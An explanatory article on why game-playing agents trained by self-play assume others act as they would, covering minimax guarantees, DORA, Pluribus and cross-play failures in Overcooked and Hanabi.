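# Using one's own policy as a model of others, and why it fails with people

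## What does it mean to use your own policy as the model of others?

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having copies of it act as the other players. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, list Go, chess, poker and video games among the areas where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise.

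A program trained this way has only played with or against copies of itself, so it has learned to play well with players who act as it would in their place. The assumption that other players will act this way is called the own-policy model of other players. Programmers sometimes write it into the code deliberately, but more often it comes from the training without anyone stating it. It works very well in some games and fails badly in others. A very small game is enough to show how training produces it.

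### Two cooks in a kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple kitchen simulation based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a grid of floor tiles, counters, dispensers and pots. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup they serve earns both cooks 20 points. At each time step, a cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front.

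That is a game in the technical sense because it has states (where everyone and everything is), a set of actions for each agent, a rule that turns the current state and everyone's actions into the next state, and rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The game is cooperative because both cooks receive the same points, whereas in a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss.

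If the free floor forms a ring one tile wide around a central counter, cooks walking in opposite directions meet and block each other. In a simplified version, each cook makes one choice, which way round to walk, and the pair delivers one soup if they walk the same way and none if they don't.

| Points for both cooks | Partner walks clockwise | Partner walks anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks clockwise | 20 | 0 |
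| Agent walks anticlockwise | 0 | 20 |

If the partner walks clockwise with probability $q$, the agent earns $20q$ on average by walking clockwise and $20(1-q)$ by walking anticlockwise. So clockwise is the better choice whenever $q$ is above one half. The policy that scores highest against a given policy of the other players is the best response to it. In symbols, agent $i$'s best response is

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

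where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies and $U_i$ for the total reward that agent $i$ can expect.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. The ring has three equilibria: both cooks walk clockwise, both walk anticlockwise, or both toss a fair coin every time. Tossing coins earns them only 10 points on average, but neither cook has a better option, because the two directions earn the same on average when $q = 1/2$. The clockwise and anticlockwise equilibria earn the same points as each other. They are conventions, meaning equally workable ways to coordinate, each of which works only if both parties use it.

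One source of a cook's policy is recorded play. In behaviour cloning, a programmer collects the states that people faced and the actions they took, then uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the action from the state. If those people all walked clockwise, the cloned policy will too.

Self-play needs no recordings because both cooks run the same policy. Suppose this policy starts out random but by chance leans slightly towards clockwise, with $q = 0.52$. Then clockwise earns 10.4 on average and anticlockwise 9.6, so training increases $q$, which widens the gap and increases $q$ further. The pair ends up walking clockwise every time. If the policy had leaned slightly towards anticlockwise instead, the pair would have ended up walking anticlockwise every time, with the same score.

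### Three places where the agent stands in for everyone else

The first place is training, as in the ring. For symmetric zero-sum games, Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the substitution as a formula. If $\pi_i$ is the learner's policy and $s$ the state, the other player's policy is

$$\pi_j(\cdot \mid s) = \pi_i(\cdot \mid \psi(s)),$$

where $\psi$ is a function that swaps the seats. In chess, write the state as $s = (x, y)$, with $x$ the positions of the learner's pieces and $y$ those of the opponent's. Then $\psi(s) = (y, x)$: turn the board round and apply the same policy. In the kitchen, $\psi$ would exchange the two cooks' positions and whatever they are carrying.

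With that substitution the other player drops out of the problem. The chance that the learner's action $a^i$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ becomes

$$p^{\pi}(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^j} \pi(a^j \mid \psi(s))\, p(s' \mid s, a^i, a^j),$$

that is, the game's own rule for what happens next, averaged over what the learner would have done in the other seat. From the learner's side there is now just an environment that reacts in a certain way, and any method for training a single agent will do.

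DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero both practiced only against versions of themselves, but they differed in which version they used. AlphaGo Zero generated its practice games with the best version so far, and a newer version replaced it only after winning 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero always used the latest version.

A program also uses its own policy as a model of its opponent when it searches, or looks ahead before moving. This practice is older than machine learning in games. Plaat (2026) points out in *Learning to Play* that even minimax, the classic chess procedure of picking the move whose worst outcome is least bad, is a kind of self-play, because it applies the same algorithm to both sides. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero searches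 with a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. To choose a move, AlphaZero plays out many imagined continuations. At every position in them, it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good results for the side to move. So when AlphaZero plays a person, it prepares for roughly the reply it would make itself.

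Finally, an agent can use its own policy to infer its partner's goal from the partner's actions. Suppose the policy depends on a goal $g$ as well as on the state, and the agent sees its partner turn towards the dish dispenser. For each possible goal, the agent computes the probability that its own policy would have made that turn from the partner's position. If the probability is 0.9 for "serve the finished soup" and 0.1 for "fill the other pot", and the agent had no prior reason to favour either, it puts 90% on serving. Self Other-Modeling, a method that Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, works in roughly this way. If the model is wrong, the agent may form a false belief about the partner's goal as well as mispredict the partner's next move.

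These uses also differ in how visible they are. An engineer can find the opponent's moves in the code of a search, and can find the goal inference too. A policy that came out of self-play and runs without any search, such as the clockwise-walking cook, maps states to actions and contains no explicit prediction of anybody. The assumption that others act the same way is present only in that the policy is a good response to copies of itself.

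### Why anyone would do this

Historically, this approach has mostly worked. In a 1959 IBM Journal paper, Samuel described a checkers program that looked several moves ahead, assuming that the opponent would always try to minimise the program's score. The program calculated that score with its own evaluation formula, so the imagined opponent judged positions by the same formula. Samuel also had the program play both sides, which he found especially useful early in learning. After eight to ten hours of machine play, it had learned to play better than he did.

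Backgammon allows a clean comparison between copying people and learning without them, because Gerald Tesauro tried both. His program Neurogammon learned by supervised training on 400 recorded expert games, all of which Tesauro had played himself, according to Plaat. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes its successor, TD-Gammon, which used one network to choose the moves for both sides, starting from random weights. Its first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of turns, while games between people take 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw board position played as well as Neurogammon. Later versions added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and one of them lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

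AlphaZero then used no human knowledge of the game beyond the rules. It overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish without losing.

Tesauro called it "liberating" to do without human teachers, since experts' beliefs about backgammon had changed a lot over twenty years and a program that imitates experts inherits their mistakes. Self-play also means that the policy always faces an opponent of comparable skill, which improves as training goes on, according to *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of search methods that use neural networks. A beginner gets more information from playing another beginner and winning about half the games than from losing every game to grandmasters. Plaat credits much of the speed of AlphaGo Zero's training to this automatic progression from easy to hard.

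During training, the own-policy model is true because the other player is the agent itself, but nothing in the procedure checks whether it stays true afterwards. Tesauro's argument also depends on the game. In backgammon, a human habit that differs from best play is an error, and a program is better off without it. But in the ring-shaped kitchen, the agent needs to know that its human partner habitually walks anticlockwise. That habit isn't an error, and the agent can't learn about it through self-play.

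People may predict each other in a similar way. According to simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal established in separate articles in 1986, we work out what others will do by running our own decision-making in their place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who mentally switches roles with the opponent, feeds the opponent's presumed beliefs and goals into the process that normally picks the player's own moves, and uses the output as a prediction. This procedure is very nearly $\psi$. The rival view, theory-theory, holds that people rely on tacit knowledge of how minds work. Its closest counterpart in machine learning is a separate opponent model trained on the other party's observed actions.

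According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, we simulate others "with adjustments for evident disparities", for instance in skill. A strong chess player teaching a child doesn't expect the child to find a six-move combination. Plain self-play makes no such adjustment and uses the same policy, unchanged, in the other player's seat.

### Four ways the other party can differ

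The purest case is two agents that differ only in convention. Suppose the clockwise cook shares the ring with a partner who learned to walk anticlockwise. Both are quick and competent, and both are trying to score the same points. Each would score 20 with a partner of its own kind, but together they score nothing, because the agent's model of its partner is wrong about which way the partner will walk.

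A difference in role or information causes trouble earlier, when the agent tries to take the other's position. Suppose a counter divides the kitchen, with the onions and dishes on one side and the pots on the other. A cook that has trained only on the pot side has never had to pass an onion across, so its policy for the other side is more or less arbitrary, and so is any prediction based on it. Hidden information has a similar effect. In chess, both players see the whole board, so an agent can take its opponent's position by turning the board round. In Kuhn poker, a toy game that *Reinforcement Learning* uses as an example, the deck is a jack, a queen and a king, and each player receives one card. A player holding the queen can't know what the opponent sees, because the opponent may have the jack or the king. The best it can do is run its own policy on both possibilities and weigh the results.

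A person may also be less skilled than the agent expects, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a moment in their kitchen. A person stands near a finished soup and a dish dispenser, while the agent faces a pot that still lacks an onion. Given the layout, the best plan is for the person to add the onion and for the agent to plate and serve the soup. But the person appears to be going for a plate. An agent that expects optimal play assumes that the person will turn round and fetch the onion, so it keeps heading for its own dish dispenser. Both are then trying to serve the same soup, and nobody is filling the pot. The agent's prediction fails because the person's plan is suboptimal, not because the person is following a different convention or can see less than the agent.

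A player sets out to exploit another only in a competitive game, so suppose the cooks keep separate scores. The agent habitually leaves a finished soup unguarded while it fetches a dish, and no copy of it happened to steal the soup during training. A rival who has noticed this can wait by the pot with a dish, even if they are a poor cook in every other way. Exploitability measures the size of such a weakness as the amount a best response gains against a policy beyond the value of the game, which is what a player can secure when both sides play perfectly. An attacker has good reason to drop the own-policy model. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built an attacker whose search takes the victim's replies from the victim's own network, while the victim still models the attacker as a copy of itself.

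These differences usually occur together in people. Someone playing with a self-play agent for the first time will probably have different habits from the agent and be slower, and may also see a different part of the kitchen. You can't tell from a low joint score which difference caused it. A person who walks the wrong way round the ring may be following another convention, may not have seen the agent coming, or may have pressed the wrong key. Learning the person's habits helps in the first case, modelling what the person can see helps in the second, and allowing for mistakes helps in the third.

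## When can an agent ignore how people actually play?

If an agent plays an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game, it will score at least as much on average against a human as it would against a perfect player, even if its model of the human is wrong in every detail. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose an attacker marches on one of two towns while a defender guards one, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. The table gives the attacker's points, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The numbers come from an example in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021).

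| Attacker's points | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes north | −1 | 2 |
| Attacker goes south | 1 | −3 |

An attacker who always goes north loses one point each time to a defender who has noticed, and one who always goes south loses three. The attacker does better by choosing between them at random. If the attacker goes north with probability $p$, the attacker's average score is $1-2p$ when the defender guards north and $5p-3$ when the defender guards south. At $p = 4/7$ both equal $-1/7$, so the attacker averages $-1/7$ even if the defender knows $p$. Similarly, a defender who guards north with probability $5/7$ holds the attacker to an average of $-1/7$, whatever the attacker does.

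Von Neumann's theorem is that these two numbers always match in a finite two-player zero-sum game:

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two players' policies, which may be random, and $u$ is the first player's average score. In plain words, it makes no difference which player has to reveal a policy first. The number $v$ is the value of the game.

Now take any equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$. By definition $y^*$ is a best response to $x^*$, and since the second player wants the first player's score to be low, no other policy can push that score any lower:

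$$u(x^*, y) \geq u(x^*, y^*) = v \quad \text{for every } y.$$

None of this depends on how the opponent thinks. Someone who has odd habits, misreads the board or presses the wrong key is still playing some strategy $y$.

The same inequality makes equilibria interchangeable. Suppose two programs trained separately and reached different equilibria of the same game. The first program's policy secures at least $v$ against any opponent, and the second's concedes at most $v$ to any opponent. When they play each other, the score is therefore exactly $v$ and neither can gain by changing its policy, so the two policies also form an equilibrium. The clockwise and anticlockwise equilibria of the ring-shaped kitchen can't be mixed in this way.

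### Two trees, one mistake

Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to show why human error helps the agent in one and hurts it in the other. In both games, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right.

In the competitive game, the human wants the agent's score to be low. The agent predicts that if it goes left, the human will go left too, leaving the agent with a low score. So it goes right, where it expects 3 points. The human then picks the wrong branch, and the agent gets 7.

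In the other game, both players receive the same points. The agent goes left because the best outcome in the tree, worth 8, is on that side, and it expects the human to go right to reach it. The human goes left instead, and both get 1 point, the worst outcome.

The agent has made the same mistake about the human both times: it expected optimal play. What differs is the kind of forecast that this produces. If $a$ is the agent's move and $h$ the human's reply, the agent forecasts $\min_h u(a,h)$ in the competitive game and $\max_h u(a,h)$ in the cooperative one. Whatever the human really does,

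$$\min_h u(a,h) \;\leq\; u(a,h) \;\leq\; \max_h u(a,h),$$

so the competitive forecast is a floor and the cooperative forecast is a ceiling. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why self-play programs could beat human experts at Go and other competitive games without ever having met a human in training.

The floor is guaranteed only if the agent calculates it correctly, though. If the agent overlooks one of the opponent's replies, its worst possible payoff may be lower than the floor it calculated.

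### A superhuman player with a large hole

Diplomacy shows how large that gap can be. In this board game, players try to conquer Europe by writing orders for their units and revealing them simultaneously. The full game has seven players, but a popular two-player version, France against Austria, is zero-sum. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal combinations of orders in a single turn, so no program can check them all.

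Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA on the two-player version of Diplomacy with no human games. On each turn, DORA's network proposes about 50 plausible sets of orders for each side, and DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among them. It also tries small changes to the proposals and adds any that would do better. So the orders DORA considers for its opponent come from the same network that proposes its own.

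During DORA's development, a program playing France had an army deep in Austrian territory and overrated its position because none of the replies it considered for Austria could dislodge the army. Austria had more than four million legal sets of orders, and exactly two of them could. Human players quickly spotted them, and the final version of DORA finds one too.

That final version played 26 games against five top players of the variant, including the one ranked first on the site webDiplomacy. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, for a raw average of 87%. DORA randomizes among possible orders, and some of its random picks were lucky. After correcting for that luck, Bakhtin and colleagues put the average at 78%.

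DORA's developers also trained a program solely to beat it. The program started from DORA's own networks and kept learning while DORA stayed fixed, with access to the probabilities DORA would use each turn. It won 90.5% of the time. When DORA searched for extra actions during play as well as in training, the program still won 85.8%. A true equilibrium policy that plays both sides equally often can't average less than 50% against anyone, so DORA's exploitability is at least 40 percentage points without the extra search and at least about 36 with it.

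So DORA beat people because it was much better at ordinary play and they didn't find its weaknesses in the games they had, not because of the minimax theorem. Bakhtin and colleagues don't find the exploiter's success surprising, because attacking a fixed policy is much easier than building one that is hard to attack. The attacker doesn't need to keep its own play unpredictable. Superhuman Go programs also turned out to have weaknesses, some simple enough for amateurs to exploit.

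The proof that DORA's learning method reaches an equilibrium covers only an idealised version, which stores a separate value for every position, considers every legal action, visits every position infinitely often and gradually shrinks its learning rate to zero. The real program uses neural networks, a short list of candidate actions and a fixed learning rate. Theory and practice differ in a similar way for any game too big to solve exactly.

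### What the guarantee requires

If an agent plays only an approximate equilibrium, its guarantee weakens by however much a best response can gain against that strategy. The guarantee weakens more when the players' interests aren't opposed or when there is a third player, because then even an exact equilibrium can leave an agent badly off.

When players' interests are not opposed, an agent can get their conventions wrong. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest case. Agents that invented a language through self-play alone would almost certainly not arrive at English, however much computing power they had.

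In a three-player game, an equilibrium policy can fail to protect an agent because both opponents can change their play at once. MacQueen and Wright (2023) give a small example in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. Players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes, and everyone scores zero. Neither attacker gains by turning on player 0 alone, because that leaves them undefended against the other. But if both attack player 0, each gains a point and player 0 loses two despite following an equilibrium policy, when defending would have kept player 0 at zero.

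Equilibria are also no longer interchangeable. In the Lemonade Stand Game, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each work out a different equilibrium and take their own place in it, they will probably end up unevenly spaced.

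Even where the guarantee holds in full, it only protects against losing. Suppose the defender of the two towns always guards south. The equilibrium attacker still averages $-1/7$, while an attacker who noticed the pattern would go north every time and earn 2 per round. But an attacker who always goes north loses a point per round once the defender notices. Brown and Sandholm add that, outside small games, the known methods for exploiting an opponent need far more observations than a person does.

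In larger games, an equilibrium policy usually benefits from an opponent's mistakes, because many bad moves lose to good play. But it doesn't steer towards positions where a particular opponent is likely to go wrong. That matters in odds chess, where the stronger player starts with fewer pieces and needs the weaker one to blunder.

### Six-player poker: success without the guarantee

Brown and Sandholm's program, Pluribus, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where the theorem doesn't apply. It learned through self-play, starting from random play, in eight days on a single 64-core server. After each simulated hand, the algorithm calculates what one player would have earned from alternative decisions and makes the better ones more likely in future. It can look up how the other players would have responded because they are all copies of the same program. This procedure provably approaches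 an equilibrium with two players, but there is no such proof for six.

When Pluribus searches ahead during play, it loosens the own-policy model slightly by letting each player continue with any of four policies. One is the policy from self-play, and the other three are variants of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. This makes Pluribus less likely to choose a plan that works only if everyone plays exactly as it would.

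In the first test, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Brown and Sandholm measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Pluribus won an average of 48 per hand after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 25. In the second test, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias lost 40 per hand and Chris Ferguson lost 25, over 5,000 hands each. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, later added Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker. He roughly broke even, losing 5 per hand with a standard error of 10. These margins are noisy, but Pluribus was clearly competitive with professionals even though it had no model of them and never adapted to their play.

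Self-play worked in poker partly because players have little opportunity to communicate or collude, as Facebook AI points out, so the joint attack on player 0 is hard to organise. MacQueen and Wright give two conditions that together limit how much worse a self-play policy can do against strangers than it did in training. The game nearly breaks down into separate two-player contests, one for each pair of players, and the players' policies are close to equilibrium within each pair. The three-player example meets the first condition perfectly but fails the second, since player 0 relaxes even though each of the other two could profit by attacking. In experiments on Leduc poker, a much smaller game, MacQueen and Wright found signs that self-play settles on policies that roughly satisfy both conditions. It is a reasonable guess that this carries over to Texas hold'em. In seven-player Diplomacy,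 however, players have to support each other's attacks to make progress, and DORA did poorly there among players that imitate people.

### Mixed teams in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag

Some self-play agents have also done well with human teammates, which looks like evidence against the second tree. The best-known is OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although people abandoned 3,140 of those games and 29 teams found ways to beat it.

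These examples are all competitions between two sides, so they fit the minimax picture, but OpenAI (2019) also let people control some of the heroes on the program's team. The program had only played with copies of itself, and its developers had expected mixed teams to need special training. The mixed teams worked without it, and testers said they felt supported. One tester, the commentator Sheever, said of a bot teammate, "He tried to help me, thinking 'I'm sure she knows what she's doing'", and added that she hadn't known what she was doing. That's an anecdote, but it is what you'd expect from a program that treats its teammate as another copy of itself. OpenAI published no measurement of how well the mixed teams coordinated.

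In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a version of the shooting game Quake III in which two teams steal each other's flags. Instead of using plain self-play, they trained 30 different agents together, with changing teammates and opponents. Pairs of agents captured 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. In a tournament with 40 people, human-agent pairs also captured more flags than human pairs. Participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the people, and they didn't know which players were machines, according to PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*.

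Carroll and colleagues object that the agents' individual ability may explain such results, without any real coordination. The agents responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48%. Fast reactions don't fully explain their success, because agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds still won most of their games, and strong human players beat them only 21% of the time, as Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report in *Capture the Flag*. But an agent can also be better at navigating or deciding when to defend, and those are individual skills too.

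The one figure that seems to bear directly on teamwork doesn't settle whether the agents cooperated with their human teammates. In the original tournament, people beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only 5% of the time. A strong player improves almost any team, so the result could look much the same if the agent had ignored its human partner and gone for the flag. A better test is a task that one player can't do alone. Carroll and colleagues included one in their kitchen experiments, using a layout in which neither cook can serve a soup without the other's help.

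## Why do agents trained with their own copies fail with partners trained separately?

Two agents trained by the same program can each play a game well with their own copy, yet score nothing when they play it together. To test for this, researchers use cross-play, in which they run the program twice with different random numbers and pair an agent from one run with an agent from the other. The two agents share the rules, the rewards, the learning algorithm and usually the network design, so they differ about as little as separately trained agents can. But each run rewards an agent for working well with its own copy, and when several conventions work equally well, agents from different runs often learn different ones.

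### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever, once. If they pull the same lever, both get its points, and otherwise they get nothing.

"Both pull lever 3" is an equilibrium, and the same goes for every other lever, including the one that pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, since nothing scores higher with a copy, and chance decides which. Whatever lever one run has settled on, another run has a one in nine chance of having picked it too, so the expected cross-play score is

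$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 1 + \tfrac{8}{9} \times 0 \approx 0.11.$$

In Hu and colleagues' lever game, two players score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Players who have never met can both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one of its kind, and they then score about eight times as much as players who each pick a 1-point lever at random score on average. Self-play never picks the 0.9 lever, because an agent paired with its own copy can match on any lever and would score a tenth of a point less on that one. In 30 training runs, the self-play agents scored 1 with their own copies but failed with agents from other runs.

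Pulling the 0.9 lever is the better choice even if there is only a modest chance that a stranger has reasoned the same way and will pull it too. Suppose the stranger pulls it with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the nine others at random. Then the 0.9 lever earns $0.9r$ on average and any other lever earns $(1-r)/9$, so the 0.9 lever is better when $r$ exceeds about 0.11. With a self-play agent, the 0.9 lever earns nothing because $r$ is zero.

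In game theory, equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium the players end up in. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes zero-shot coordination, or working well with a new partner without joint practice, as an equilibrium selection problem. The game has several high-scoring equilibria, and the players have to choose matching parts of the same one without talking.

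Some games also have an option that is safe with anybody. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give this example, in which both players receive the points shown:

| Points for both players | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
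| Agent plays C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best self-play score is 2, which a pair gets by always playing A or always playing B. A and B are equivalent under the rules, so about half of all training runs should settle on each. When agents from two separate runs are paired, they then score 2 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of 0. An agent that plays C gets 1 whatever its partner does.

### Why more training doesn't close the gap

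Write $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ for the total reward that two players can expect when one follows $\pi^1$ in the first seat and the other follows $\pi^2$ in the second. A training run produces a policy for each seat, $\pi = (\pi^1, \pi^2)$, and its self-play return is simply

$$J_{SP}(\pi) = J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

The cross-play return of runs $A$ and $B$ averages over the two ways of seating them:

$$J_{XP}(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\right].$$

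For the clockwise and anticlockwise cooks in the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play returns are 20 and the cross-play return is 0.

Self-play training increases $J_{SP}$, which depends only on the run's own policies. Now let $\phi$ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. If both players in a run switch to the relabelled policy, they score exactly what they did before:

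$$J_{SP}(\phi(\pi)) = J_{SP}(\pi).$$

A convention that rests on an arbitrary choice has alternatives that work equally well. Training longer or on a bigger computer doesn't change this, so it gives an agent no reason to move towards the convention from a separate training run. It mostly makes the agent follow its own convention more reliably.

This can leave cross-play no better than it was before training. Trained cooks from different runs earn 20 points in the ring half the time and nothing the other half, which averages 10, the same as untrained cooks who choose by coin toss. In the game with actions A, B and C, training makes cross-play worse. Two players who choose at random average 5/9 of a point, while two players trained in separate runs average 0.

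The failure comes from what the training rewards, so changing the reward can help. Forkel and colleagues proved that a large enough bonus for random play makes every training run reach the same policy, though sometimes a poor one. Their proof applies to an idealised learner that stores a separate value for every situation.

### Some of the gap has nothing to do with conventions

Two agents may score poorly in cross-play because they follow different conventions, or because one leads the other into a situation that never came up in its training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows the second problem with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is even for one animal and odd for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, scoring 10 points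 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a button here, since any button gives Bob the answer. But in self-play Alice comes to favour particular buttons, so Bob learns what only a few of the bulbs mean. Gessler and colleagues trained ten such pairs, and agents from different pairs did badly together. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

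Gessler and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the original Overcooked kitchens. For each kitchen, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more that started their practice games from varied states. They collected these states by letting the agents play in every pairing and saving every tenth state. Each agent still trained only with its own copy.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with own copy | Ordinary self-play: with other runs | Varied starts: with own copy | Varied starts: with other runs |
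|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the kitchens had almost no gap originally. In Forced Coordination, varied starts reduced the gap from 61 points to 8, so unfamiliar situations had caused nearly all of it. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations are the main cause of the gap in Overcooked generally. That seems too strong for Coordination Ring, which has a ring-shaped floor, because 71 of the original 118 points remained there. A disagreement about which way to walk would leave a gap like that, although we can't confirm this from the scores alone.

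### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to make conventions matter more. Cooks see only the area around them, the game has several ingredients, and the recipe varies at random. A display shows the current recipe, but only to a cook standing near it. A pair loses points for serving the wrong soup, so its score can end below zero.

In one layout, Grounded Coordination Simple, one cook can see the recipe on a display and the other has to make the soup. The first cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to the other, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by signaling the recipe with a private code, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged 154 points with their own copies and −55 with agents from other training runs. In recordings of games with unfamiliar partners, agents stood still or kept delivering the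 wrong soup. The button is like the 0.9 lever because using it lowers the score slightly but means the same thing to every partner.

Another layout, Demo Cook Simple, has no button, and a cook can work out the recipe only by watching which ingredients its partner puts in the pot. Self-play agents scored 172 with their own copies and 36 with agents from other training runs. Varying the starting positions raised the cross-play score to 112, so unfamiliar situations accounted for more than half of the gap there. In the layout with the button, the same change raised the score only from −55 to −17, so most of that failure seems to come from the codes themselves.

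These scores are averages, and some pairs did much better than others. The standard deviation of the cross-play scores was 82 in the layout without the button and 124 in the layout with it. The layout with the button is not too hard for unfamiliar partners. Chirra and colleagues report that by November 2026, language models that write and test a policy as a computer program had reached 137 points in it across runs, but these models were told to write for unknown partners.

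### What a blue hint means

The private codes are easiest to see in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five people. Each player holds their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand but their own. The team tries to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses a token from a limited supply, and playing three wrong cards ends the game.

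Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell the players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. People do this by asking why a partner gave a hint, but self-play agents can give a hint any meaning, as long as both copies use it.

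Bard and colleagues found that one agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card in its hand was probably safe to discard. An agent from another run used different colours to indicate which card to play. Hu and colleagues describe a worse mix-up, in which one agent named a particular colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

There is no reason for two runs to agree on such a code. The rules of Hanabi treat the five colours alike, so the colours can be swapped around in $5! = 120$ ways without changing the game. A code that gives each colour its own meaning therefore has 120 equally good versions. Even if two runs produced the same code apart from the choice of colours, they would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching completely.

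Bard and colleagues trained agents for 20 billion steps and paired the ten best from separate runs. All ten scored at least 20 points with their own copies, but their scores fell sharply with each other, and some scored close to zero with all nine others. Hu and colleagues got a similar result with a different learning method. Their agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with each other, although these agents also differed in network design, which probably widened the gap. But another self-play agent they tested scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random numbers.

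The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. Bard and colleagues also trained a simpler agent, Rainbow, which remembered only the most recent action. Its runs all learned nearly the same strategy, which was mostly to give number hints, usually to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the short memory reduced the number of strategies Rainbow could learn. Its best run scored 20.64 in self-play, about two points below the best of the agents with longer memories.

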